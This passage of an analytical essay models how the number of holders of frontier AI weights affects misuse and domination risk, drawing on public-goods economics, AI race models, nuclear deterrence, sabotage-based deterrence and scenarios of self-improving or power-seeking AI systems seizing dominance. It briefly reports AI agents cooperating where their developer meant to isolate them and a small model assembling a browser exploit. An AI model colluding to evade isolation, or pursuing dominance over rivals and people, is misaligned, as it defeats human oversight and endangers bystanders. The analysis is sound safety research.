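| 10 | 2% | 9.6% | 11% | 3.6% | 6% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 19% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 39% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

With *s* fixed, a few holders are much safer than one, and fifty are much more dangerous than either. The total is approximately *n* × *a* × *s* + *d*/*n*. Its slope is zero where *a* × *s* = *d*/*n*², so the safest number of holders is about:

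√(*d* / (*a* × *s*))

Here the best number is √20, or about 4.5. Because of the square root, it rises slowly as *d* increases. Even if a lone holder were certain to seize power (*d* = 1), the best number would be only about ten. With *d* at 0.2, each holder's chance of carrying out a successful attack would have to be about 1 in 12,500 for fifty holders to be best, and 1 in 5 million for a thousand. Someone who wants the public to have frontier weights therefore has to believe that successful attacks are extremely unlikely or that extra holders greatly improve defense.

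With *s* falling, fifty holders are the safest of the numbers in the table. But misuse risk quadruples between one holder and ten before it declines, and it doesn't drop below its starting level until the thirty-eighth holder. The rise doesn't show in the total because domination risk falls so quickly at first. If *d* were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the total would be 2.9 percent at one holder, 3.8 percent at ten and 0.4 percent at fifty.

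### Getting past the peak

If the number of holders grows gradually, it has to pass through the dangerous middle range in the table before it reaches a safer level.

If the misuse figures with *s* falling are annual and the world adds one holder a year, the chance of at least one successful attack on the way from one holder to fifty is about 62 percent. Over the same fifty years, the chance would be about 37 percent with a single holder and about 16 percent with fifty holders throughout. Slowly increasing the number of holders can therefore be riskier than keeping one, even if having fifty from the start would be safer.

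A decade of more burglary or credit card fraud might be worth accepting for a century of better security. But better security later can't make up for a catastrophe that kills most people or permanently destroys vital systems. Pluralists therefore need to argue that the transition to many holders would be safe enough, as well as that the world would be safer afterward.

The formula treats each holder's contribution to defense as available immediately, so these numbers seem to favor adding all fifty holders at once. If fifty holders received the weights while defenses were still at the one-holder level, misuse risk in the first year would be about 37 percent, as much as a single holder would create in fifty years. The period of high risk is shortest when holders and defenses increase quickly together, which is very hard to arrange if defenders take years to install what they build.

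Misuse risk peaks higher when each new holder does less to reduce an attempt's chance of success. When *s* falls as e^(−*kn*), the peak comes at 1/*k* holders. If each new holder cut an attempt's chance of success by about 1 percent instead of 9.5, misuse risk would peak at about 31 percent, with a hundred holders.

### Best shots and weakest links

How quickly *s* falls depends on how individual efforts combine into protection. Economists often assume that people's contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contribution provides, as when one person's success is enough for the whole community.

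Finding a flaw in a widely used program is close to a best-shot problem, because once one holder finds it, the manufacturer can write a fix that every user can install. If each holder independently has a chance *q* of finding the flaw in time, the chance that all *n* holders miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls exponentially as *n* rises. The example in which *s* falls describes this kind of defense, with *q* at about 9.5 percent. Designing a vaccine is similar, since one good design could protect everyone once factories can make it.

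Installing the fix is closer to a weakest-link problem, where the result depends on whoever does it worst. For a pump controller, the water utilities do the installing, so extra holders who don't run a utility barely change *s*, as in the example with *s* fixed.

Protecting weights from theft is also a weakest-link problem, but here each holder is a link. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with five holders and 64 percent with fifty.

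Most defenses combine these types. Many searchers may find nearly every flaw, while a few organizations never install the fixes. The chance of a successful attack would then fall toward a floor above zero. Suppose the floor is 1 percent, with *s* = 0.01 + 0.49 × e^(−0.1*n*). Misuse risk rises to nearly 4 percent around ten holders, falls to 1.3 percent at about fifty-four, then rises to 2 percent at a hundred and 18 percent at a thousand. A defense that stops 99 of 100 attacks can therefore work very well for a limited group of holders and still fail when anyone can download the weights.

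### Will the extra holders defend anyone?

A holder who could find flaws in other people's software may have no reason to look for them. Hirshleifer concluded that people voluntarily provide too little of a public good, and that the shortfall is worse than in the standard case under a best-shot rule and much milder under a weakest-link rule. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions. This is a problem for pluralists, because the defenses that gain most from having more holders are the ones people are most tempted to leave to somebody else.

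Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the same ideas to computer security. In his model, each person benefits if a system works and decides how much effort to put into it. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort and everyone is identical, total effort stays the same however many people join. Each person stops when another hour would burden him more than it would benefit him, and if others have already supplied that many hours, he adds none. The socially best amount of effort grows with the group because more people benefit, so the shortfall grows too. With such free riding, *s* stays fixed even if every newcomer is capable and well-meaning.

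People's costs and benefits differ, and Varian found that this changes the result. When efforts add up, the person with the lowest costs relative to benefits determines the system's reliability. A larger group is likely to include someone with lower relative costs, so reliability improves. Under a weakest-link rule, the person with the highest relative costs determines reliability, so a larger group is less reliable.

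Even the favorable case may not satisfy the 1/*n* condition. Suppose *x* hours of total effort reduce the chance of failure to e^(−*x*), and that a working system is worth 1 to each person. Someone whose effort costs *c* an hour keeps going until e^(−*x*) = *c*, so the chance of failure equals the lowest cost in the group. If costs range evenly from 0 to 0.2, the lowest of *n* costs averages 0.2/(*n* + 1). Using this as the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is:

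0.2 × *a* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

Misuse risk rises from 0.1 × *a* with one holder toward 0.2 × *a* with very many. It nearly doubles even though defense improves greatly, at almost the rate needed to keep the risk from rising.

Free riding isn't inevitable. Companies pay researchers who report flaws, and some holders would look for them for the sake of their reputation. Varian also showed that a fine can produce the right amount of effort in the additive case, if the person who can prevent failure most cheaply has to pay what a failure costs everyone else. He recommended a standard of care for the weakest-link case that everyone must meet, with liability for those who fall short. A government could adopt these measures without changing who holds the weights.

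### When attack and defense grow together

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the closely related question of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict, with the ratio between their investments unchanged. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

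Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random and neither more than *N*. The attacker can expect to have this many that the defender missed:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws on average. That rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when the defender has found all ten. When both sides invest little, they usually find different flaws, so both can succeed at once. As they invest more, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker few to use.

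This pattern appears when four conditions hold: full protection at any one point stops an attack there, enough investment lets the defender fully protect every point, less investment leaves gaps the attacker can exploit, and the whole attack fails if it fails at every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If the defender fires one interceptor at each attacking missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred.

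Garfinkel and Dafoe varied how much attackers and defenders invest, not how many holders there are. Their result still applies fairly well to the number of holders if each newcomer adds to attack and defense in the same proportion and defenders share what they find. Pluralists can then make a much stronger claim than usual, because once defenders have fixed every flaw, more attackers with the model would find nothing to exploit.

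However, investment can grow without new holders. Three companies with ten times the computing power could search for flaws on everyone's behalf, so the benefits of large-scale searching are a reason to search more, whoever does it. In the zero-day model, the set of software flaws is also fixed. If AI helps programmers write far more code, new flaws could appear faster than defenders remove old ones, and defenders would then never reach the safe end of the curve.

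*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later advantage for defense also depends on companies spending money on security. In the zero-day formula, if the defender finds no flaws, the attacker can use every flaw it finds. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race in which defensive investment itself makes additional attack more effective relative to additional defense, so a defender's initial advantage can erode as its spending grows. This advantage compares only the next unit of effort on each side, so overall security could still be improving while the advantage shrinks.

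Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily favor attackers or defenders. In Varian's analysis of one attacker and one defender, the advantage goes to the side whose cost of effort is lower relative to what it stands to gain, so an AI model that halves both sides' costs leaves the same side ahead. If that side is the defender, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If it is the attacker, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces attacks.

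Nobody has measured how *s* changes with the number of holders of a real frontier model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting software flaws can also help attackers, and that many questions remain open about how to favor defenders over attackers.

### Holders who are not independent or not alike

The formulas so far treat holders as separate and interchangeable, but real holders who download the same file know and miss many of the same things.

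*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a group of AI monitors whose errors are correlated because they all use one foundation model. If the correlation is *r*, adding monitors can't reduce the variance of the group's error below *r* times that of a single monitor. With a correlation of 0.5, the group's variance is 55 percent of a single monitor's with ten monitors and just over 50 percent with a thousand, so no number of them is better than two independent monitors.

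Something similar could happen to best-shot defense. If a thousand holders all use Kimi K3 to search the same program, most of them may overlook the same flaw, so *s* soon stops falling. Each holder is still a potential attacker, though. A fault in the shared model could also disable many holders at once. But when defenders and attackers use the same model, the correlation helps defenders, because attackers are more likely to find flaws that defenders have already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that a higher correlation between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender.

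Attacks can also be correlated. If somebody publishes a technique that makes an attack possible with any copy of the model, holders who would have acted at different times might all act in the same week. With fifty holders and *s* fixed at 0.5, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is 39 percent. If all fifty succeed together or not at all, the chance falls to 1 percent, but success would mean fifty catastrophes at once, and emergency services would be unable to respond to most of them.

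When holders differ, the condition for adding one more depends on who it is. Let *A* now be the sum of the existing holders' chances of attempting an attack. A newcomer with chance *b* lowers the expected number of successful attacks only if:

(*A* + *b*) × *s*(*n* + 1) < *A* × *s*(*n*)

If five holders each have a 2 percent chance, *A* is 0.1. If *s* starts at 0.5, adding a sixth holder with the same chance lowers the risk only if that holder brings *s* below about 0.417. A carefully vetted hospital network with a 0.1 percent chance only has to bring *s* below about 0.495, which it might do by finding a few flaws in medical software.

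This is the strongest formal reason to treat holders under contract differently from people who download published weights, because only a developer that selects holders can check whether each is likely to add more protection than danger.

Differences between holders also affect domination risk. If fifty parties have the weights but only three have enough chips to use them on a large scale, it makes more sense to divide *d* by three than by fifty. In the example, domination risk would then be 6.7 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

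### Races between developers

More developers can also increase risk by making each of them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the winner's safety level, so skipping precautions makes a team more likely to win and makes a disaster more likely if it does.

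A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, *e*, measures how much each dislikes another team's success. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capability. When they know neither, the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Adding teams can raise this risk because each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous. The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

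| What each team knows | Skill matters less (*µ* = 1): two teams | Skill matters less (*µ* = 1): five teams | Skill matters more (*µ* = 5): two teams | Skill matters more (*µ* = 5): five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams lowers the risk only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Current AI developers publish benchmark results and watch one another closely, so their situation seems closer to the bottom row.

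In recent economic models, more developers also increase risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled labs that choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

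The 75 percent figure is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between two labs and three is more informative than the level of risk. Gan kept the industry's total danger at a given speed constant as labs joined, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. Risk stops rising at four labs because they have reached the maximum share of computing power they can spend on research in the model. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

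In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) keep the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. The firms then shift resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them. But adding a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, so the character of the newcomer matters here too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms will pause voluntarily, but it models only two firms, so it can't show the effect of adding more.

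All of these models are about developers. A university that downloads a finished model to study it isn't competing to build the first superintelligence, so giving it the weights doesn't make OpenAI hurry. Publishing weights could still affect the race by helping weaker developers catch up. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.4 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, has a safety level of 0.8. If a rival uses published weights to cut that lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

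Gan reached the opposite conclusion about a more extreme kind of openness. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's model, this would cut the chance of catastrophe with three labs from 75 percent to 6 percent. But the model only includes catastrophes in which an AI fails or escapes control, so it leaves out the risk that published findings could help terrorists. Gan also notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. A company that releases an older model while secretly training a better one still has a strong incentive to race.

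## Whether holders of equal models would restrain one another

Domination risk fell quickly in those examples because the formula assumed that rivals hold one another back. Nobody has yet seen several parties with superhuman AI confront each other. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, whose spread political scientists have argued about for decades.

### "More may be better"

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that a slow increase in the number of nuclear states could make war less likely. He noted that the major powers had gone 35 years without a general war, whereas only 21 years separated the two world wars. He thought peace had lasted longer because two superpowers had replaced a larger group of great powers and both had nuclear weapons.

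Kenneth Waltz argued that states with conventional weapons can risk war because they expect that any defeat would come late and do limited damage. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 on scant information, expecting an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful over Cuba in 1962 because each had little to gain and might lose everything.

Waltz distinguished defense, which means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence, which means convincing it that punishment will follow even if the victim can't stop the attack. Deterrence doesn't require precise estimates of strength, because a government has reason enough to hold back whether it may lose two cities or ten. A state with a small arsenal can therefore deter one with a much larger arsenal, provided that some of its weapons survive a first strike.

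Waltz and Scott Sagan later debated the question in a book with the same title. Sagan's chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, revises an article he published in 1994. He doubted that states would behave as sensibly as Waltz expected, because large organizations with fixed routines and narrow interests manage their nuclear weapons. In his account, deterrence is stable only if a state that already has the weapons does not attack a rival that is still building them, both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody uses the weapons by accident or without authority.

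Sagan found that the United States had trouble with the first two. In August 1953, General Nathan Twining warned the other military chiefs that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, and he wanted the country to be ready for general war before then. President Truman had already fired the head of the Air War College for advocating preventive war to the press. Eisenhower also rejected preventive war, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a starving, ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

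The Air Force also planned to move its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, though a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed those bases. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation got the plan changed only by going around the bomber command to more senior officers. The Navy's leaders were reluctant to develop the submarine missiles that became the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy.

Some of Sagan's evidence supports Waltz, however. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but held back, largely because the Soviet Union might retaliate. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared to strike China, but Soviet leaders didn't approve the attack, partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. In both cases a third party with nuclear weapons helped prevent an attack, which is what pluralists expect rival holders to do.

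Arms Control Wonk's short blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) describes the debate as an unfair fight, since Waltz needs to be right every time and Sagan only once. This is a good point about a war that would end civilization. But the world wars killed tens of millions of people, and Waltz can count in his favor any similar war that deterrence prevented.

The number of pairs in which deterrence could fail also grows faster than the number of holders. With *n* holders, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two holders make one pair, ten make 45, and eighteen, the largest number of nuclear states Waltz mentioned, make 153. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of war in a given year, the chance of at least one war among eighteen holders that year would be about 14 percent. Most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel, so the real chance would be much lower, but it would still depend on the pairs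 most likely to fight.

### What deterrence needs from AI holders

Deterrence works best when victims can identify the attacker and strike back, when the attacker has something to lose, and when there are few parties to watch. States, companies and individuals who hold AI models meet these conditions to very different degrees.

A ballistic missile shows where it came from. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt an attacker who expects to stay hidden. If an attack would gain the attacker *g*, punishment would cost it *L*, and the chance of identification and punishment is *p*, then deterrence requires:

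*p* × *L* > *g*

If punishment would harm an attacker a hundred times as much as the attack would benefit them, even a 2 percent chance of identification is enough to deter them. A government that risks nuclear retaliation is roughly in this position, but the chance of identification matters much more for a thief who expects only a few years in prison. Identification also gets harder as the number of holders grows, because investigators have more suspects.

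Retaliation depends even more on the kind of holder. Weights easily survive an attack because the holder can keep copies in many places, but the data centers needed to run them on a large scale are conspicuous and can't be moved. A nuclear state could still retaliate with missiles, but then it would be mainly the missiles that deterred an attacker. A company has few lawful ways to punish an attacker beyond suing or helping the police. If a gang uses Kimi K3 to attack a hospital, the hospital's own copy may help it repair its computers, but it won't deter the gang. The risk of arrest might deter the gang, whether or not the hospital has a copy.

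Most governments, companies and people have plenty to lose, but the holders most likely to cause a catastrophe are those who don't. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, even though the police could easily reach its members. Evidence that threats deter the average holder therefore does little to show that publishing the weights is safe.

Waltz himself thought two great powers were steadier than several. With several, he argued, it is often unclear who threatens whom and who will deal with a new danger, yet there are too few powers for any of them to ignore what is happening. He also thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons had spread slowly, reaching seven states in 35 years. He didn't expect new nuclear states to become great powers, since that also takes wealth and other resources. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First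 Century*, warned that even a world of several regional nuclear rivalries might be unmanageable in a way that the Cold War was not.

"More may be better" was about a gradual increase to perhaps eighteen nuclear-armed states, with two superpowers far ahead of the rest. It gives some support to having several national AI programs, but it has very little bearing on thousands of people downloading a model at once.

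Waltz also expected nuclear deterrence to withstand technical progress. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a new missile doesn't do this to an old one, because missiles don't have to fight other missiles. AI models used for hacking are more like battleships, because a network defended by last year's model may be defenseless against this year's. Sagan worried about the period in which one side has the weapon and the other is still building it. That period ended once the Soviet Union had forces that could survive an attack. With AI, such a period could begin every time a developer pulls ahead.

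### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), that doesn't require rivals to have equal models. A state that is about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it controls the system or loses control of it. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has much less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

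The methods escalate. A government begins by spying on the rival project. It might then recruit an insider to tamper with the training data, or quietly corrupt the training so that the finished model underperforms. If that isn't enough, it can openly attack the computers that control a data center's cooling or power supply. Next, it can bomb the data center, and after that threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably make bombing unnecessary.

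Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be very hard to protect a project against all of this. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want this vulnerability to last, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other. They propose agreements not to fortify data centers, and want governments to build them far from cities.

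All of this assumes a few states that can watch one another. Each must know enough about the others' projects to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service, and must not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose inspections and a clear understanding of how each side would escalate. They also say that chips must be kept from extremists, because the scheme works only among rational actors.

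Publishing weights doesn't strengthen this kind of deterrence. A state can disable a rival's data center with spies, hackers or missiles even if its own models are mediocre, but it can't do much about a dangerous model that ten thousand people have already copied. The threat of such attacks restrains states that are building new models but doesn't protect against holders who misuse existing ones.

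Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. This makes the proposal's covert attacks easier to carry out but weakens them as a deterrent. A developer that doesn't realize it has been punished may start again, and one with an innocent software fault may blame a foreign government. A government that waits until a rival's project is clearly dangerous may also be too late to stop it, while one that acts early may attack a harmless project.

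In *The Manhattan Trap*, written before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024) raised a serious objection to relying on fear of this kind. Criticizing the idea of an American race to superintelligence, they argued that if superintelligence would let one state overpower all others, rivals have a rational reason to attack before it is finished. A rival might prefer a limited strike, hoping that the war would stay limited too. Having non-nuclear methods available could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

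Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to keep states from racing, while Katzke and Futerman emphasize that sabotage could start a war if states race anyway. Their disagreement depends largely on whether governments can keep sabotage small. Nobody knows whether they can, and they have not had the decades of crises in which nuclear powers could learn each other's limits.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with mechanisms for verifying compliance. They think such an agreement is possible because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it believes the other will, and races only for fear that the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

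Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

Under these illustrative numbers, an agreement also becomes harder as the number of holders grows. If one racer is enough to spoil it, and a state is 90 percent confident in each of the others independently, then *p* is 0.9 with one rival, about 0.53 with six, which is barely enough, and about 0.48 with seven, which is too low. Eight reasonably trustworthy states could therefore end up in a race that would have been avoided if there were only two. Better verification would help by raising each state's confidence in the others.

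### Equal weights and unequal computing power

Two holders of the same model may have very unequal power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. If one holder has the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3's developer recommends and another has 640,000, the second can run ten thousand times as many copies and search ten thousand programs for flaws in the time the first takes to search one.

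Unequal computing power matters most for defense, which Waltz distinguishes from deterrence. A defender with few chips may be unable to find its own weaknesses before a larger rival does. Deterrence is less demanding because a small holder only has to be able to do unacceptable damage, which is why a country with ten nuclear missiles can deter one with a thousand.

If a small holder can do enough damage with its copy to deter a great power, then a malicious small holder can use the same capability to cause a catastrophe. A small holder that can't do that much damage has to rely on defense, where it is badly outmatched. It can still use its copy to expose wrongdoing or support a legal challenge, as pluralists hope people would do against a coup, but this works best where courts and elections still function.

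In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg raises an even harder problem for the balance of power he proposes. Once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. But he thinks a self-improving system might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity. It could then surpass everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's computers.

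The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the system has a fraction *f* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. It has more effective computing power than all the others together if *f* × *k* is greater than 1 − *f*, or in other words if:

*f* > 1/(*k* + 1)

The system needs about 9 percent of the world's computing power if *k* is 10, and just under 1 percent if *k* is 100. Raw computing power may not translate directly into the ability to win a conflict, but a gap this large would very likely matter.

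Zuckerberg considers the possibility that several labs could reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. He doesn't find this fully reassuring, since there may be no way to ensure that the resulting systems are benevolent. He mainly proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing a large majority of it to what people want done.

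But a system running on a minority of the computers could still have most of the intelligence. Suppose 90 percent of computing power serves people at ordinary efficiency, and a self-improving system uses the other 10 percent a hundred times as efficiently. The system then has about eleven times as much effective computing power as everyone else. Zuckerberg's proposal therefore works only if the labs pass improvements on to people's agents almost as quickly as the system discovers them. A lab that wanted to stay ahead of its competitors would have a reason to delay.

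The faster the systems improve, the closer together the labs must be to preserve a balance. A two-month lead means a fourfold advantage if efficiency doubles every month, and about a 400-fold advantage if it doubles every week. Zuckerberg says competitors copy innovations within months, which would be fast enough in the first case but probably not in the second. Published weights that are half a year old would help very little in either case.

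### When more than one power survives

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked whether a world with powerful AI systems that pursue their own goals would end up with one dominant system or several. In their basic model, the leading system attacks as soon as it can, and a second system tries to finish its defenses first.

Each system first needs a period of development, which the model assumes is equally long for both. The leader then takes time *A* to prepare and carry out its attack. The second system starts later, with a lag of *G*, and takes time *D* to prepare a defense. Since the development period is the same on both sides, it cancels out, and the leader wins if:

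*A* < *G* + *D*

A defender that starts late must complete its defense in less time than the attack takes. If an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3, both systems survive only if the defender starts less than 27 days after the leader. If defense takes longer than attack, the leader wins even if both start at the same time.

Slowing every system down can help the one that is behind. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack takes 100 units of time, defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the defender is ready after 101 units, one unit too late. If scarce resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer, the defender is ready after 126 units and the attack takes 150. Both systems then survive, even though the lag is still 51 units.

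With a different set of guesses, in which the lag lasts months and attack and defense take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attack will probably be quicker than both defense and the lag. Although they favor a world with several powers, their model therefore suggests it may not come about by default.

The same inequality can apply to people who hold models, if one of them could permanently disable a rival. Open models have trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. A defender relying on downloaded weights would survive only if the attack took longer than that lag plus the time the defender needed to prepare. A competing lab two months behind the leader would be in a much better position. On this reasoning, keeping several developers close to the frontier does more to prevent domination than publishing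 older weights to millions of people.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems decide whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.6, and a failed attack at 0.5. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If a failed attack is instead worth 0, because other powers would retaliate or stop trading with the leader, it attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think more rivals could make failure worse for the leader by joining in these sanctions.

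More rivals also discourage an attack because the attacker has to divide its resources and must beat all of them to become dominant. New competitors can shorten the lag between first and second place by entering between them. But the benefit depends on the rivals having different weaknesses, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor a more varied population of systems.

In the basic polarity model, a system is also less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is in the lead, because preparing an attack instead of a defense could be fatal if a rival is secretly ahead. This conflicts with Waltz, who thought that clear knowledge of relative strength prevents wars. A nuclear attacker that knows the situation also knows that it will suffer terrible retaliation. In the model, however, a successful attack disables the victim permanently, so a leader that is certain of its position has little to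 fear. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend could therefore discourage attacks between two states that can both retaliate, but tempt a state to attack if it learns that it is far enough ahead to prevent retaliation.

People could fare badly even if several powers survived. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each AI system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single dominant system would then have a 10 percent chance of being friendly to people, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be. They tentatively prefer the large population because the friendly systems could protect people or bargain for them, but they acknowledge that a long conflict among the systems could kill human bystanders. The friendly systems might also lose such a conflict.

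Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference applies only once such systems exist. Adding projects makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI, and harder to find and disable it, so they say that more projects may not make people safer overall.

### Rivalry in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

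The race model predicts this, since a leader in that model takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Close rivals may stop Anthropic from dominating the world, but they also gave it a reason not to pause when its safeguards fall short. When pluralists say that rivals restrain one another, they usually mean the first effect. One company's policy can't show how large the second effect is, but it does show that a developer known for caution would not promise a pause that its competitors might ignore.

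In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that many AI agents had cooperated where OpenAI meant to isolate them (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This happened inside one company, so it doesn't test whether rival holders would restrain each other.

Competition produced a more encouraging result in September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Anthropic's commitment had made it easier for OpenAI, its closest rival, to promise the same, or perhaps had made refusing more embarrassing.

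A company gives up much less by matching a pledge to admit evaluators than by matching a pause, and a promise doesn't show what the evaluators will be able to see or stop. Still, in Sagan's history, civilian analysts noticed the danger to the American bombers and pressed a reluctant organization to deal with it, which suggests that outside evaluators could do something similar at AI companies.

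## Whether wide access helps cyber defenders more than attackers

Rival superhuman AIs have never confronted each other, so the best evidence on whether spreading capable models protects people comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders already use similar models on the same computer networks. Most of this evidence dates from a few months in 2026, and some of its main sources are companies with products to sell.

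### The work on each side

An attacker first finds a flaw in a program, then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended, such as run the attacker's commands. The first machine the attacker breaks into rarely holds anything valuable, so they usually have to take passwords or access keys from it, use them to reach other machines, and leave a way back in that survives a restart.

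A defender who finds the same flaw has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every machine that runs the program. If an attacker has already broken in, the defender also has to detect the intrusion, work out which machines and keys the attacker has compromised, and repair or replace them all.

AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Either side can have a model search code for flaws day and night. The biggest change has been in writing exploits, which used to take a specialist days or weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from Z.AI, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's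 time and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

A model can also draft a fix quickly, but someone responsible for the program has to decide whether to trust it, and then thousands of other people have to install it. Installation may require shutting down equipment, such as a hospital's scanners, and a model can't authorize that.

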